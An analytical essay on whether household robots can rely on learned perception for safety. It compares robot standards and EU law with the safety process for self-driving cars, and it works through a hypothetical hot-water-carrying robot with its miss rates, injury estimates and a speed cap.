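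A mandatory annex sets the performance required of each safety function. As in ISO 13849, the required level depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and whether people could avoid it. A learned detector that performed a safety function would have to meet the same kind of requirement as a laser scanner. The draft tells manufacturers to apply IEC TS 62998-1, but its list of required standards doesn't include ISO 21448 or any document on AI. A manufacturer using a learned detector would therefore have to work out much of the safety argument alone.

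In mid-2026, ISO listed the final draft as awaiting approval. It doesn't appear to have published the new edition since, so the 2014 edition still applies.

A separate standard for household robots, IEC 63682, is at an earlier stage. BSI, the British standards body, released a draft in January, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026). Until the IEC agrees on a final text, the requirements for sensing may change, and it remains open whether a learned detector could perform a safety function.

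Humanoids present another problem because many of them need power to stay upright. Cutting power to a factory arm's motors usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on a person nearby. It therefore needs working motors, sensors and balance control to reach a safe state, much as a driverless car needs brakes and steering to pull over.

An ISO group started work on a standard for such robots in July 2025 and expects to take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta, a component supplier that belongs to the group, says the standard should define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That could allow learned detectors, but the group has not settled the requirements, and its standard covers only industrial robots.

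A study group at IEEE has also published a framework for classifying humanoids, measuring their stability and making their interactions with people safe. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reports that the group's leader expected finished standards in 18 to 36 months, or between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman argues that companies can't safely deploy humanoids close to people before then. That may be an overstatement, because a company could build a safe robot without a standard, but customers would have little to check its claims against. 1X began taking orders for NEO a month after the article appeared.

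### The missing counterpart to ISO 21448

Robot standards don't appear to have an equivalent of ISO 21448, but they contain parts of one. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, requires designers to look for hazards whether or not anything has broken, and to consider foreseeable misuse. A careful engineer following it could discover that steam from a kettle obscures a robot's camera view. ISO 13482 also covers hazards from a robot's wrong decisions, and IEC TS 62998-1 covers the limits of sensors.

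But none of these standards sets out the whole process of systematically searching for triggering conditions, setting an acceptance criterion and testing for unknown hazards. This gap matters far more for a network that has to recognise a child than for a scanner that stops an arm when anything comes near.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess six categories of higher-risk products, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Two of the categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such a system built in. Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves.

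The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term includes a network that developers train and then freeze before sale. On that reading, almost any learned person detector with a safety function would need outside assessment. On a narrower reading, only a detector that kept learning in the customer's home would need it, so many of the networks that household robots are likely to use would be exempt.

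The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and space, allow people to correct it at any time, and record data about safety decisions. These requirements don't specify how often a detector may miss a person.

The Regulation may also not cover every household robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a manufacturer might argue that a robot sold for laundry and cooking is such an appliance. The draft of ISO 13482, however, includes an annex linking its requirements to the Regulation, apparently in the expectation that the Regulation will cover at least some service robots.

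Machinery with AI safety components was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of those rules, according to Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the amending law.

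Ståhl and Romani write for Europe's trade union confederation, which fears that the new requirements will be weaker. Supporters of the change reasonably wanted to spare manufacturers from following two overlapping laws, but the change leaves a period of up to 19 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the AI Act's detailed rules on matters such as training data. Manufacturers can rely on technical standards written for the AI Act during that period, but as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't require.

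The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or convenience don't count. If the Commission carries this definition over to machinery, a robot maker could describe its scene-understanding network as a convenience feature and rely on a certified speed cap for safety. That would be reasonable for a robot that folds towels, but not for one that carries boiling water, because a speed cap does little to prevent scalds.

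## Where the comparison between roads and homes holds and fails

Robot standards give makers no settled way to show that a neural network can safely control a household robot's speed, force or reach. Makers might point to self-driving cars instead, which already rely on learned perception in public. The argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-driving cars rely on learned perception to protect people.
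2. Their safety process and record make that reliance acceptable.
3. Household robots resemble the cars in everything that matters for safety.
4. Household robots may therefore rely on learned perception in the same way.

Few people defend the whole argument. Exponent calls cars a roadmap for other machines and recommends borrowing methods from them, but it doesn't claim that the cars' record is evidence that robots are safe. In Embedded's podcast episode *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, Koopman tells engineers to apply his car examples to whatever they are building, but most of those examples are warnings. James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, reports a talk in which Koopman used robotaxis as the main example for a field that includes household robots. Koopman also said that people are mistaken if they think testing alone produces safety. A robot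 maker can use these lessons whether or not the cars' record is evidence that robots are safe in homes.

The claims about cars also need qualifying. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that several kinds of sensor are indispensable, which is another reason not to apply the company's record to a robot with only cameras. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman asks why companies are expanding their fleets when the cars still make basic errors, such as driving the wrong way. Low injury rates don't fully resolve this objection, because Koopman thinks safety drivers or remote monitors could prevent these errors now.

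Even if both claims about cars are true, the conclusion still depends on how closely a home resembles a road.

### What cars and household robots share

Cars and household robots both work in places where nobody can list everything that might happen, and both can do harm even when every part works as designed. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a typical mistake in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*. During a test, one of the company's robots had to put away kitchen utensils. It couldn't open the drawer, so it opened the oven beside the drawer and started putting the utensils in there. Waymo's cars made a similar mistake when they drove into closed lanes, because the space was physically free but the software had misjudged what it was for.

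Some of the engineering carries over too. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Michal Siwinski of the chip-design company Arteris calls the car industry "probably the best proxy" for robots, and Nvidia says it is applying its car safety programme to them. Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight, which makes engineering software, stresses that robots move and fail differently from cars and that regulation for them is less developed. Both views can be right, since engineers can use the same simulator for a car and a robot and still find different hazards.

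Household robots also have some advantages over cars. A 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 40 km/h has about 123,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 30-kilogram robot such as NEO has 15 joules at 1 m/s. If the robot reacts in 0.5 seconds and slows at 2 m/s², it stops within 0.75 metres, compared with 16 metres for the car. Its perception only has to be right at close range, although its own arm or a laundry basket may block the view. It also works in the same rooms with mostly the same people every day.

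Levine argues that dropping a fragile object is "a lot less bad" than hitting somebody with a car. He adds that developers can choose tasks, places and hardware that make safety problems less severe. But he says safety is a much bigger issue in homes than in more structured workplaces, where a robot may have only trained people around it.

### Necessity for a car, choice for a robot

The most important difference is that a car has to rely on perception, because no speed is both harmless and useful for it. At 5 km/h, a 10-kilometre taxi trip would take two hours, and the car could still crush somebody.

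A household robot can often work under a fixed speed cap instead. In home trials by the robotics company Sunday, its robot Memo folded about 15 garments per job. If a robot needs a minute for each garment at full speed, a fixed cap at a quarter of that speed would lengthen the job from 15 minutes to an hour, which hardly matters if the family is out or asleep.

The difference affects how a maker can justify the remaining risk. Under ISO 21448, developers may argue that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A taxi company can say that driving at walking pace isn't practicable, which supports using perception-based limits in a car. The maker of a laundry robot can't easily say that folding slowly isn't practicable, so the same principle may count against using perception-based limits in the robot.

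Moving slowly does make a robot worse at some jobs. A robot meant to steady an older person who trips has to recognise the fall and then move quickly. For that job, as for carrying boiling water, a robot needs perception as much as an automated car does.

But the maker still chooses which jobs the robot does. Exponent points out that a less automated machine with a narrower role may be more practical than one that needs more evidence. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, sees a limit to this approach. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid, because homes normally have children, visitors, pets and clutter.

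Lee's objection is convincing for people and rooms, but less so for tasks. A maker can't reasonably sell a household robot that is safe only when no children visit, but it can sell one that folds laundry in any home and never carries hot liquids. The demands on that robot's perception would be much lower, though it would disappoint buyers who wanted a robot that cooks.

### Homes without lanes or traffic law

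Roads have lanes, signs, signals and written laws on who goes first. These make other people's behaviour easier to predict and give developers a standard to test against. Waymo, for example, sets separate criteria for obeying traffic law. Drivers also need a licence, and most pedestrians know to keep out of a car's way.

Homes have almost nothing like this. No law specifies whether a robot must wait at a doorway or how near it may come to a sleeping baby. *open questions in physical ai safety*, an essay on the GreaterWrong forum, notes that most norms of physical safety are unwritten, such as not passing someone a knife blade first. It adds that a knife that is unremarkable near an adult is an emergency near a toddler.

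Supporters of the comparison can answer that roads depend on unwritten rules too. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman calling driving "a profoundly social experience". Waymo's trouble with police officers and traffic breaks supports this. But a household robot needs such judgment more often. A car can drive for hours guided by lanes and signals, while a robot tidying a living room has to work out where each object belongs and who might trip over it.

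Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies writes in Semiconductor Engineering that a new human driver has already spent 16 to 18 years learning how people behave and how to manage risk. Much of that learning happens at home, so a household robot directly needs the knowledge that a driver uses as background.

Mistakes in a home can also cause harm much later. A car that misreads a junction usually either hits something within seconds or causes no harm. If a robot leaves a plastic spatula in the oven, nothing happens until someone turns the oven on, perhaps the next day. There is no equivalent of emergency braking for this kind of mistake, because there is no approaching collision to detect.

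Household robots may also gain less from one another's experience than cars do. Once Waymo maps an awkward junction, every car in its fleet can use the map, but a map of one family's kitchen is useless in the next house. The robot's maker can still use what it learns about common hazards, such as wet floors, but a hazard found in only one kitchen may affect only one robot, and the maker may never hear of it.

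### When touching people is part of the job

Any contact between a car and a pedestrian is a failure, so errors are easy to count and a simple backup can brake for whatever is in the way. But some household robots have to touch people. According to ISO (2014), ISO 13482 covers uses that involve such contact.

A backup that stopped the robot whenever someone came close would prevent it from helping a person out of a chair. Force limits still work during contact, but a grip within those limits can be harmful. The same gentle hold on the wrist could steady one person or trap another who is trying to get away.

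People also change their behaviour in response to the robot, which Lee considers the central engineering problem. Suppose an older man reaches for a robot's arm to steady himself. The robot detects a person inside its minimum distance and pulls the arm back, so he falls and is injured, even though the robot detected him correctly and avoided a collision. Something similar can happen on a road when a car's sudden braking surprises the driver behind, but drivers don't normally rely on other cars for physical support.

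A robot's appearance may also make people less cautious. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises law professor Ryan Calo's warning that people will bond with cute home robots, possibly at the expense of their safety. A child who has learned to stay away from moving cars may run up to a robot and hug it.

A robot that often moves near people also has more chances to make a mistake. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) assume that a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and calculate that, if it acts as intended 99% of the time, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, but if even 1 in 10,000 of these mistakes injured somebody, each robot would cause an injury about every 100 days.

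### When stopping does harm

Stopping is usually, but not always, safer for a car than driving on. On Embedded, Koopman recalls robotaxis that blocked fire-station driveways and one that stopped between firefighters and a burning car. A careful driver would have moved a few metres further to stay out of the way.

A household robot may need working perception to stop safely more often than a car does. If it freezes while tilting a pan of hot water, the water may keep pouring, and even if it is holding the pan level, a child can still pull on the handle. The safe action is to put the pan down somewhere stable and out of reach, but the robot needs perception to find such a place. A camera fault could therefore leave it unable to continue or stop safely, much like a car that has to pull over without its sensors.

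Two-legged robots also need power to stay upright. A fall that lowers a 30-kilogram robot's centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 235 joules, nearly 16 times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at 1 m/s. Capping its walking speed does not reduce the energy released by the drop. Prather says in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of balancing robots.

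Robot makers can avoid some of these problems through design, whereas carmakers can't make stopping on a motorway safe by redesigning the car. A robot with a wide, heavy, wheeled base can lose power without falling over, and one that never carries hot pans doesn't need a safe way to put them down.

### Company fleets and private owners

*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) observes that most people who talk about automated vehicles now mean robotaxis. Robotaxis are shared services whose passengers don't operate the vehicle. Waymo maintains its cars, decides where they may drive and can restrict the whole fleet when it finds a problem.

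When a family buys a household robot, much of this becomes the owner's responsibility. The owner may ignore a worn joint, never clean the camera lens, or disconnect the robot from the internet and miss a safety update. Makers could keep more control by renting robots out and inspecting them regularly, and 1X already offers NEO for a monthly fee as well as for sale. But makers still could not control the home itself, where a family may move the furniture or leave a toy on the stairs.

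Remote help is also harder in a home. Few passengers would mind a Waymo car sending staff pictures of a closed lane, but a robot that needs help in a bathroom would have to send pictures of a private room. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a home robot as a mobile camera and microphone that has memorised the floor plan and the family's schedule. Owners may reasonably switch off remote access, which would leave the robot without one of the backups that contribute to Waymo's record.

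To correct failures, companies also need recordings of them. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind cars in the systems for learning from failures in the field. iMerit has a commercial interest in this estimate, but the estimate is plausible because household robots have only begun to reach homes.

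The law also requires less information about household products than about automated cars. US companies must report serious crashes of automated cars to NHTSA whether or not the car was defective. The US Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers most household products, requires a company to report when it has evidence of a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The company has to make that judgment first, so an ordinary accident may go unreported. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation goes further and requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a product killed or seriously hurt someone. Reports under either law would not include how many hours robots had worked, so researchers would have the same problem as they do with missing mileage for cars.

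Lawsuits may not fill the gap. Koopman argues that US victims usually have to sue over a product defect, and that these cases are so expensive that a company may face no consequences for a loss below $1 million to $10 million. Damages for a burned hand would rarely reach that amount. Koopman would instead hold the manufacturer to the same duty of care as a human doing the job. Insurers might also demand safeguards, but the GreaterWrong essay points out that they can't price the risk of a learned system without a record of past claims.

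### A human benchmark for the home

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police record crashes and states estimate mileage, but nobody keeps a similar record of how often people hurt each other while clearing a table.

One solution is to judge each case by what a competent and careful human would have done, as Koopman suggests for robotaxis. This standard transfers well to homes and needs no statistics. A careful adult carrying a pan of boiling water would make sure a toddler was out of the way before crossing the kitchen, so a robot that didn't check first would fail the standard, even if nobody got burned.

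Lee warns that any such standard depends on whose behaviour counts as normal, a problem that already affects the walking speed in the formula for robot arms. Lee also argues that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

Injury statistics could provide a rough benchmark. The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects records of product-related injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The American Time Use Survey estimates how long people spend on activities such as cooking. Together they could give a rate of injuries per hour of housework, although it would exclude burns and cuts that people treat at home.

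Suppose, for illustration, that a country's people cook for 80 billion hours a year and that cooking injuries send 400,000 of them to hospital. That is one injury per 200,000 hours. By the rule of three, robots would have to cook for 600,000 hours without injuring anyone to show with 95% confidence that they were safer than people. A thousand robots cooking for an hour a day would reach that total in about 20 months.

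That comparison is too generous to the robot, because most people hurt while cooking are probably the cooks themselves, and a robot can't be injured. Sparing the cook is a benefit, but parents will also want to know how often the robot hurts somebody else. If only 5% of the injuries were to other people, human cooks would injure someone else once per 4 million hours, and the robots would need 12 million hours without an injury. That would take about 33,000 robots cooking for an hour a day for a year. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, but few of those robots will be cooking in homes.

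## A household robot put through the car safety process

Suppose a company wants to sell a wheeled, one-armed household robot that carries pans of hot water between the hob, the sink and the table. It may move at 0.8 m/s, a slow walking pace, but must slow to 0.25 m/s when its scene model (the network that labels what is in its camera images) detects a child, a pet or a wet floor. The robot is hypothetical, so all its figures are assumptions.

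### The specification

Following ISO 21448, the company starts by writing down what the robot does and where. Its operational design domain (ODD) might read:

- Floors: level, indoors, on one storey, wet or dry.
- People: anyone, including crawling babies and visitors, as well as pets.
- Light: daylight or ordinary room lighting.
- Load: one pan of up to 2 litres, no more than two-thirds full.

The company can exclude working in the dark from the robot's permitted conditions, but a bulb may fail while the robot is holding the pan, so the robot may need its own lamp.

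The robot can't brake hard without spilling the water. Braking at a rate a tilts the water's surface to a slope of about a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². In a pan 24 centimetres across, braking at 1 m/s² raises the water at the front edge by about 1.2 centimetres, and sloshing raises it further. If the company chooses a braking rate of 1 m/s² and the robot reacts in 0.5 seconds, it needs 0.72 metres to stop from 0.8 m/s and 0.16 metres from 0.25 m/s.

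The company then has to identify hazardous behaviour. Moving at 0.8 m/s near a child is the obvious example, but a child can also pull the handle of a pan when the robot carrying it is moving slowly or standing still. The speed rule itself doesn't cover this case, so testing the network wouldn't reveal the problem. The company should add a rule that if a child comes within reach, the robot must stop and keep its body between the child and the pan.

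### Triggering conditions

A search for triggering conditions might produce this list.

| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Modification |
|---|---|---|
| Child under a blanket | Few training images show covered people, so the network labels the shape as bedding | Slow down for any object on the floor that isn't on the map, whatever its label |
| Steam on the lens | The network reports an empty floor from blurred images, and nothing checks image quality | Slow down when contrast drops; add a camera low on the base |
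| Glass door | Light passes through the glass, so the software marks the way as clear and the robot may hit the door | Add an ultrasonic sensor; mark glass doors on the map |
| Dark pet on a dark floor | The image has too little contrast for the network to find the animal | Add a lamp and a thermal camera |
| Clear water on shiny tiles | The network can't distinguish water from a reflection | Always slow down near the sink and the dishwasher |

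The robot needs only a laser scanner to slow down for any unmapped object, so this rule would help with most pets as well as blankets. It would also make the robot slow down for every laundry basket.

Geometry still has limits, because the software must decide which shapes count as obstacles. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026), researchers put a mannequin in a legged robot's path. When the robot used only geometry, it didn't treat the mannequin as an obstacle and stepped on the mannequin's leg.

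The company also has to decide how readily the scene model should report a child, because more reports make the robot slower. Borg and colleagues found that their formula for choosing between trained networks involved similar trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on the formula.

### Ten misses a day

This example assumes that each robot carries hot water for one hour a day, including lifting, pouring and waiting, and meets one child, pet or wet floor in that time. It also assumes that the scene model misses 1 in 1,000 of these hazards and that 1 miss in 100 injures somebody. A fleet of 10,000 robots would then have 10,000 encounters and 10 misses a day. Although the model detects 99.9% of these hazards, the fleet would have 3,650 misses and about 36 injuries a year, or one injury every ten days.

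Each robot has 0.001 misses per hour of carrying. That is 1,000 times the limit for performance level (PL) d, which is 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour, but the two rates count different things. The PL d limit applies to faults, such as a broken speed sensor. A fault lasts until somebody finds it, and it does harm only if a hazard turns up in the meantime. A miss happens while every part is working and only when there is something to miss, and it may end with the next image.

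The company can compare the two problems by counting the encounters in which each leaves the robot moving too fast. Suppose the robot tests its speed control before each day's work, so that a fault affects at most one encounter. At the PL d limit, faults would cause fewer than four such encounters a year across the fleet, while the scene model would cause 3,650. The robot could therefore be dangerous even if its speed control met PL d.

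Suppose the company's acceptance criterion is fewer than one injury per million hours of carrying. By the rule of three, it needs 3 million hours without an injury to show this with 95% confidence. That would take 300 days with 10,000 robots and over eight years with 1,000. At the assumed miss rate, the robots would cause ten injuries per million hours, so a fleet of 10,000 would probably injure somebody within two weeks. To meet the criterion, the network would have to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 hazards.

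### How well models recognise household hazards

The miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is a guess. The nearest measurements come from vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

These models do well on written descriptions of danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built scenarios from US hospital reports. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. With generated videos of accidents, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude and 40% for GPT-5. In 56% of the videos, Gemini's estimate of the last moment to prevent the injury was within half a second of the human answer. The kitchen robot would travel 0.4 metres in half a second.

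*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 438 simulated or generated videos of a household robot doing something unsafe. GPT-5.1 missed the danger in 29% of them and warned too early, before the danger was visible, in 38%. InternVL3.5-8B, which had the best overall score, missed only 9% but warned too early in 54%. A robot that obeyed such warnings would spend much of its time moving slowly for no reason. The videos covered six types of room, but not kitchens.

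Pu and colleagues also built a monitor that uses a small, fast model and passes unclear cases to a larger one. Its average delay was 3.1 seconds. The kitchen robot would travel 2.5 metres in that time, more than three times its stopping distance.

The model that labels danger most accurately may not give the best early warnings. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three models on 34,912 images recorded by moving robots, with up to 32 images of history at a time. The models labeled each situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen was the most accurate overall, but InternVL was better at early warning in several configurations.

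Results for still images are higher. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models could tell if indoor scenes contained a hazard. Claude 4 Sonnet was right 75.6% of the time and InternVL3-8B 90.6%, but these scores are harder to interpret because they combine missed hazards with false alarms. Training on the researchers' examples raised one small model's score from 71.4% to 90.8%. The dataset would be less useful for the kitchen robot. Of its 12,720 labelled hazards, 652 are wet or slippery floors, but only 66 involve burns or scalds and one is classed as a child with access to something dangerous.

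The similarly named *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had models explore simulated homes and report hazards. GPT-5.5 found 31% of them, while a human inspector found 98% in a sample of the same tasks. GPT-5.5 missed some hazards because it explored poorly, spending 58% of its actions turning on the spot. Poor exploration matters less for a robot that only has to monitor its path. But GPT-5.5 also found only 15% of the dangerous items within a child's reach, a hazard the kitchen robot would have to avoid creating whenever it put the pan down.

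### Robots whose limits depend on meaning

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, used such a model to control a robot's movement. The model wrote rules from camera images, such as avoiding the area around a wet-floor sign, and a controller kept the robot within them. The system prevented unsafe behaviour in 28 of 30 simulated tasks where the planned route was unsafe, and in 13 of 15 on a real four-legged robot. Ordinary obstacle avoidance did not prevent it in any of these tasks.

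On 100 still images, the model predicted 85% of the unsafe areas correctly and took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, long enough for the kitchen robot to travel 3.3 metres. Ravichandran and colleagues also derived a safety guarantee, but it covers only 90% of journeys and depends on their estimate of how often the model detects hazards. A robot that made one such journey a day could fail one day in ten and still meet the guarantee. A wet-floor sign is also much easier to detect than water, and few households use one.

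Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gave the model less authority. Their controller limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle. If the robot heads straight for a stationary obstacle, the limit is

v ≤ α(r² − R²)/(2r),

where r is the distance between their centres, R is the distance at which the controller treats them as touching, and α sets how cautious the robot is. If R is 0.6 metres and r is 1.5 metres, the robot may approach at 0.13 m/s with α = 0.2, but only at 0.06 m/s with α = 0.1. The model gives each scene a caution score that can lower α. It can't raise α above a cap based on distance and speed, and if its latest score is more than 1.8 seconds old, the robot uses the cap alone.

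In simulation, this robot left 0.405 metres more room for a person than for a harmless object in the same place. When the person moved unexpectedly in a cluttered warehouse, the robot avoided a collision in every trial, while three methods without the model collided every time. The delay averaged only 0.158 seconds, because Chen and Chandra took the score from the model's output probabilities instead of waiting for a written answer.

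The small model's scores did not clearly separate people from objects. A person got 0.513, a barrel 0.479 and a hospital bed 0.553. GPT-5.6 separated people from objects far more clearly but was too slow to control the robot. If the small model fails to recognise a child, the robot won't give the child extra clearance but will still follow the geometric rule.

A robot that carries hot water also needs rules about its load. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote rules for a robot arm, such as keeping a cup of water upright and not moving it above a laptop. The arm broke no rules in 40 test movements. With collision avoidance alone, it broke them 65% of the time when it carried water near books.

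On a separate set of just over 50 rules, the model found 99% of those it should have, but 40% of the rules it wrote were unnecessary. The researchers adjusted the prompt until the model did well on this set, so the 99% may be too high. They also mapped each scene in advance and kept it still, which isn't possible in a home with a toddler.

People can supply some rules themselves. The robot in *NORM-Nav* (2026) slowed near objects such as vehicles when instructed to. A parent could similarly tell a household robot to slow down near a playpen, but would have to think of the danger first.

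### The calculation with measured rates

The next table replaces the assumed miss rate with results from these experiments. It keeps the other assumptions, including one injury per 100 misses.

| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Misses a day | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 0.1% | 10 | 36 |
| Rules from camera images, simulated robot | 6.7% | 667 | 2,400 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, household videos | 8.7% | 868 | 3,200 |
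| Rules from camera images, real robot | 13% | 1,333 | 4,900 |
| GPT-5.1, household videos | 29% | 2,922 | 10,700 |

These numbers are not forecasts, because the experiments used deliberately hazardous cases and general-purpose models, some of which are now more than a year old. A network trained specifically to find children, pets and water might do much better, and it would usually get several images of a child before the robot came close. The real-robot figure is also very uncertain. With 2 failures in 15 tasks, the true failure rate could be from about 2% to 40%.

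The company needs to know how often a robot misses a real child, pet or puddle in a home, and none of these experiments measured that. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a miss.

### The top of the safety case

In a safety case modelled on UL 4600, the top claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe for everyone in the home while it carries hot water. The table lists the main sub-claims and marks those that have no evidence.

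| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The speed control enforces whichever limit applies | Available from standard tests and failure rates |
| The robot can slow down and stop without spilling | Available from tests with full pans |
| The robot works only within its ODD | Partial: a light sensor and a map cover some conditions |
| The scene model reports 999 in 1,000 children, pets and wet floors in time | **None** |
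| The robot detects when steam or dirt has degraded its cameras | **None** |
| A robot moving at 0.25 m/s doesn't scald a child it has detected | **None** |
| At most 1 miss in 100 injures somebody | **None** |
| After a fault, the robot puts the pan down out of a child's reach | **None** |
| The company finds out about misses in customers' homes | **None** |

The ODD claim is weaker if a vision-language model has to apply the limits. Jindal and colleagues told models what a robot could lift or grip, then asked them to point to suitable objects in an image. The models' choices broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

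Detecting a child "in time" is also difficult. The robot takes 1.05 seconds to react and slow from 0.8 to 0.25 m/s, travelling 0.69 metres as it does. A child running towards it at 10 km/h covers 2.9 metres in the same time. The scene model would therefore have to detect the child from about 3.6 metres away, which is the full length of many kitchens. If the child runs in through a nearer door, the robot will still be moving too fast when they meet, even with perfect perception.

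The company can test some of these claims with child-sized dummies and temperature sensors. It can't justify the rest under UL 4600 by assuming that a parent is watching.

### A permanent cap of 0.25 m/s

The company could cap the robot's speed at 0.25 m/s, so that at least its choice of speed would not depend on the claim about 999 in 1,000 hazards. If the robot is moving for 5 minutes of each hour of carrying, it covers 240 metres at 0.8 m/s. The same distance takes 16 minutes at 0.25 m/s, so the cap adds 11 minutes a day. A single 4-metre trip to the sink takes 16 seconds instead of 5.

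In return, no perception error can leave the robot moving at 0.8 m/s. On the original assumptions, all 36 injuries disappear, but only because those assumptions treat the slow robot as harmless. A more realistic estimate is

injuries = N·[m·q_fast + (1 − m)·q_slow],

where N is the number of encounters, m is the miss rate, and q_fast and q_slow are the chances of injury per encounter at each speed. The fleet has 3.65 million encounters a year. If even 1 slow encounter in 100,000 ends in a scald, that adds about 36 injuries a year. The cap also lengthens the time spent carrying hot water from 60 to 71 minutes a day, so encounters would rise by about 18% if they depend on time.

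| Miss rate | Injuries a year if perception sets the speed | Injuries a year with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (real robot) | 4,900 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 43 |
| 1 in 5,500 | 43 | 43 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37 | 43 |

On these assumptions, the faster robot is safer only if its scene model misses fewer than about 1 hazard in 5,500. The company would need about 16,500 varied encounters without a miss to show that with 95% confidence. Until then, it would be accepting injuries in order to save 11 minutes a day.

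The capped robot still relies on perception to stop when a child reaches for the pan. As in Chen and Chandra's design, the company could let the network make the robot more cautious but never faster.

A lid that locks before the arm lifts the pan would help whether or not the network detected the child. The capped robot causes about ten injuries per million hours of carrying. If the lid prevented nine in ten of them, the rate would fall to about one per million hours, roughly the company's limit.
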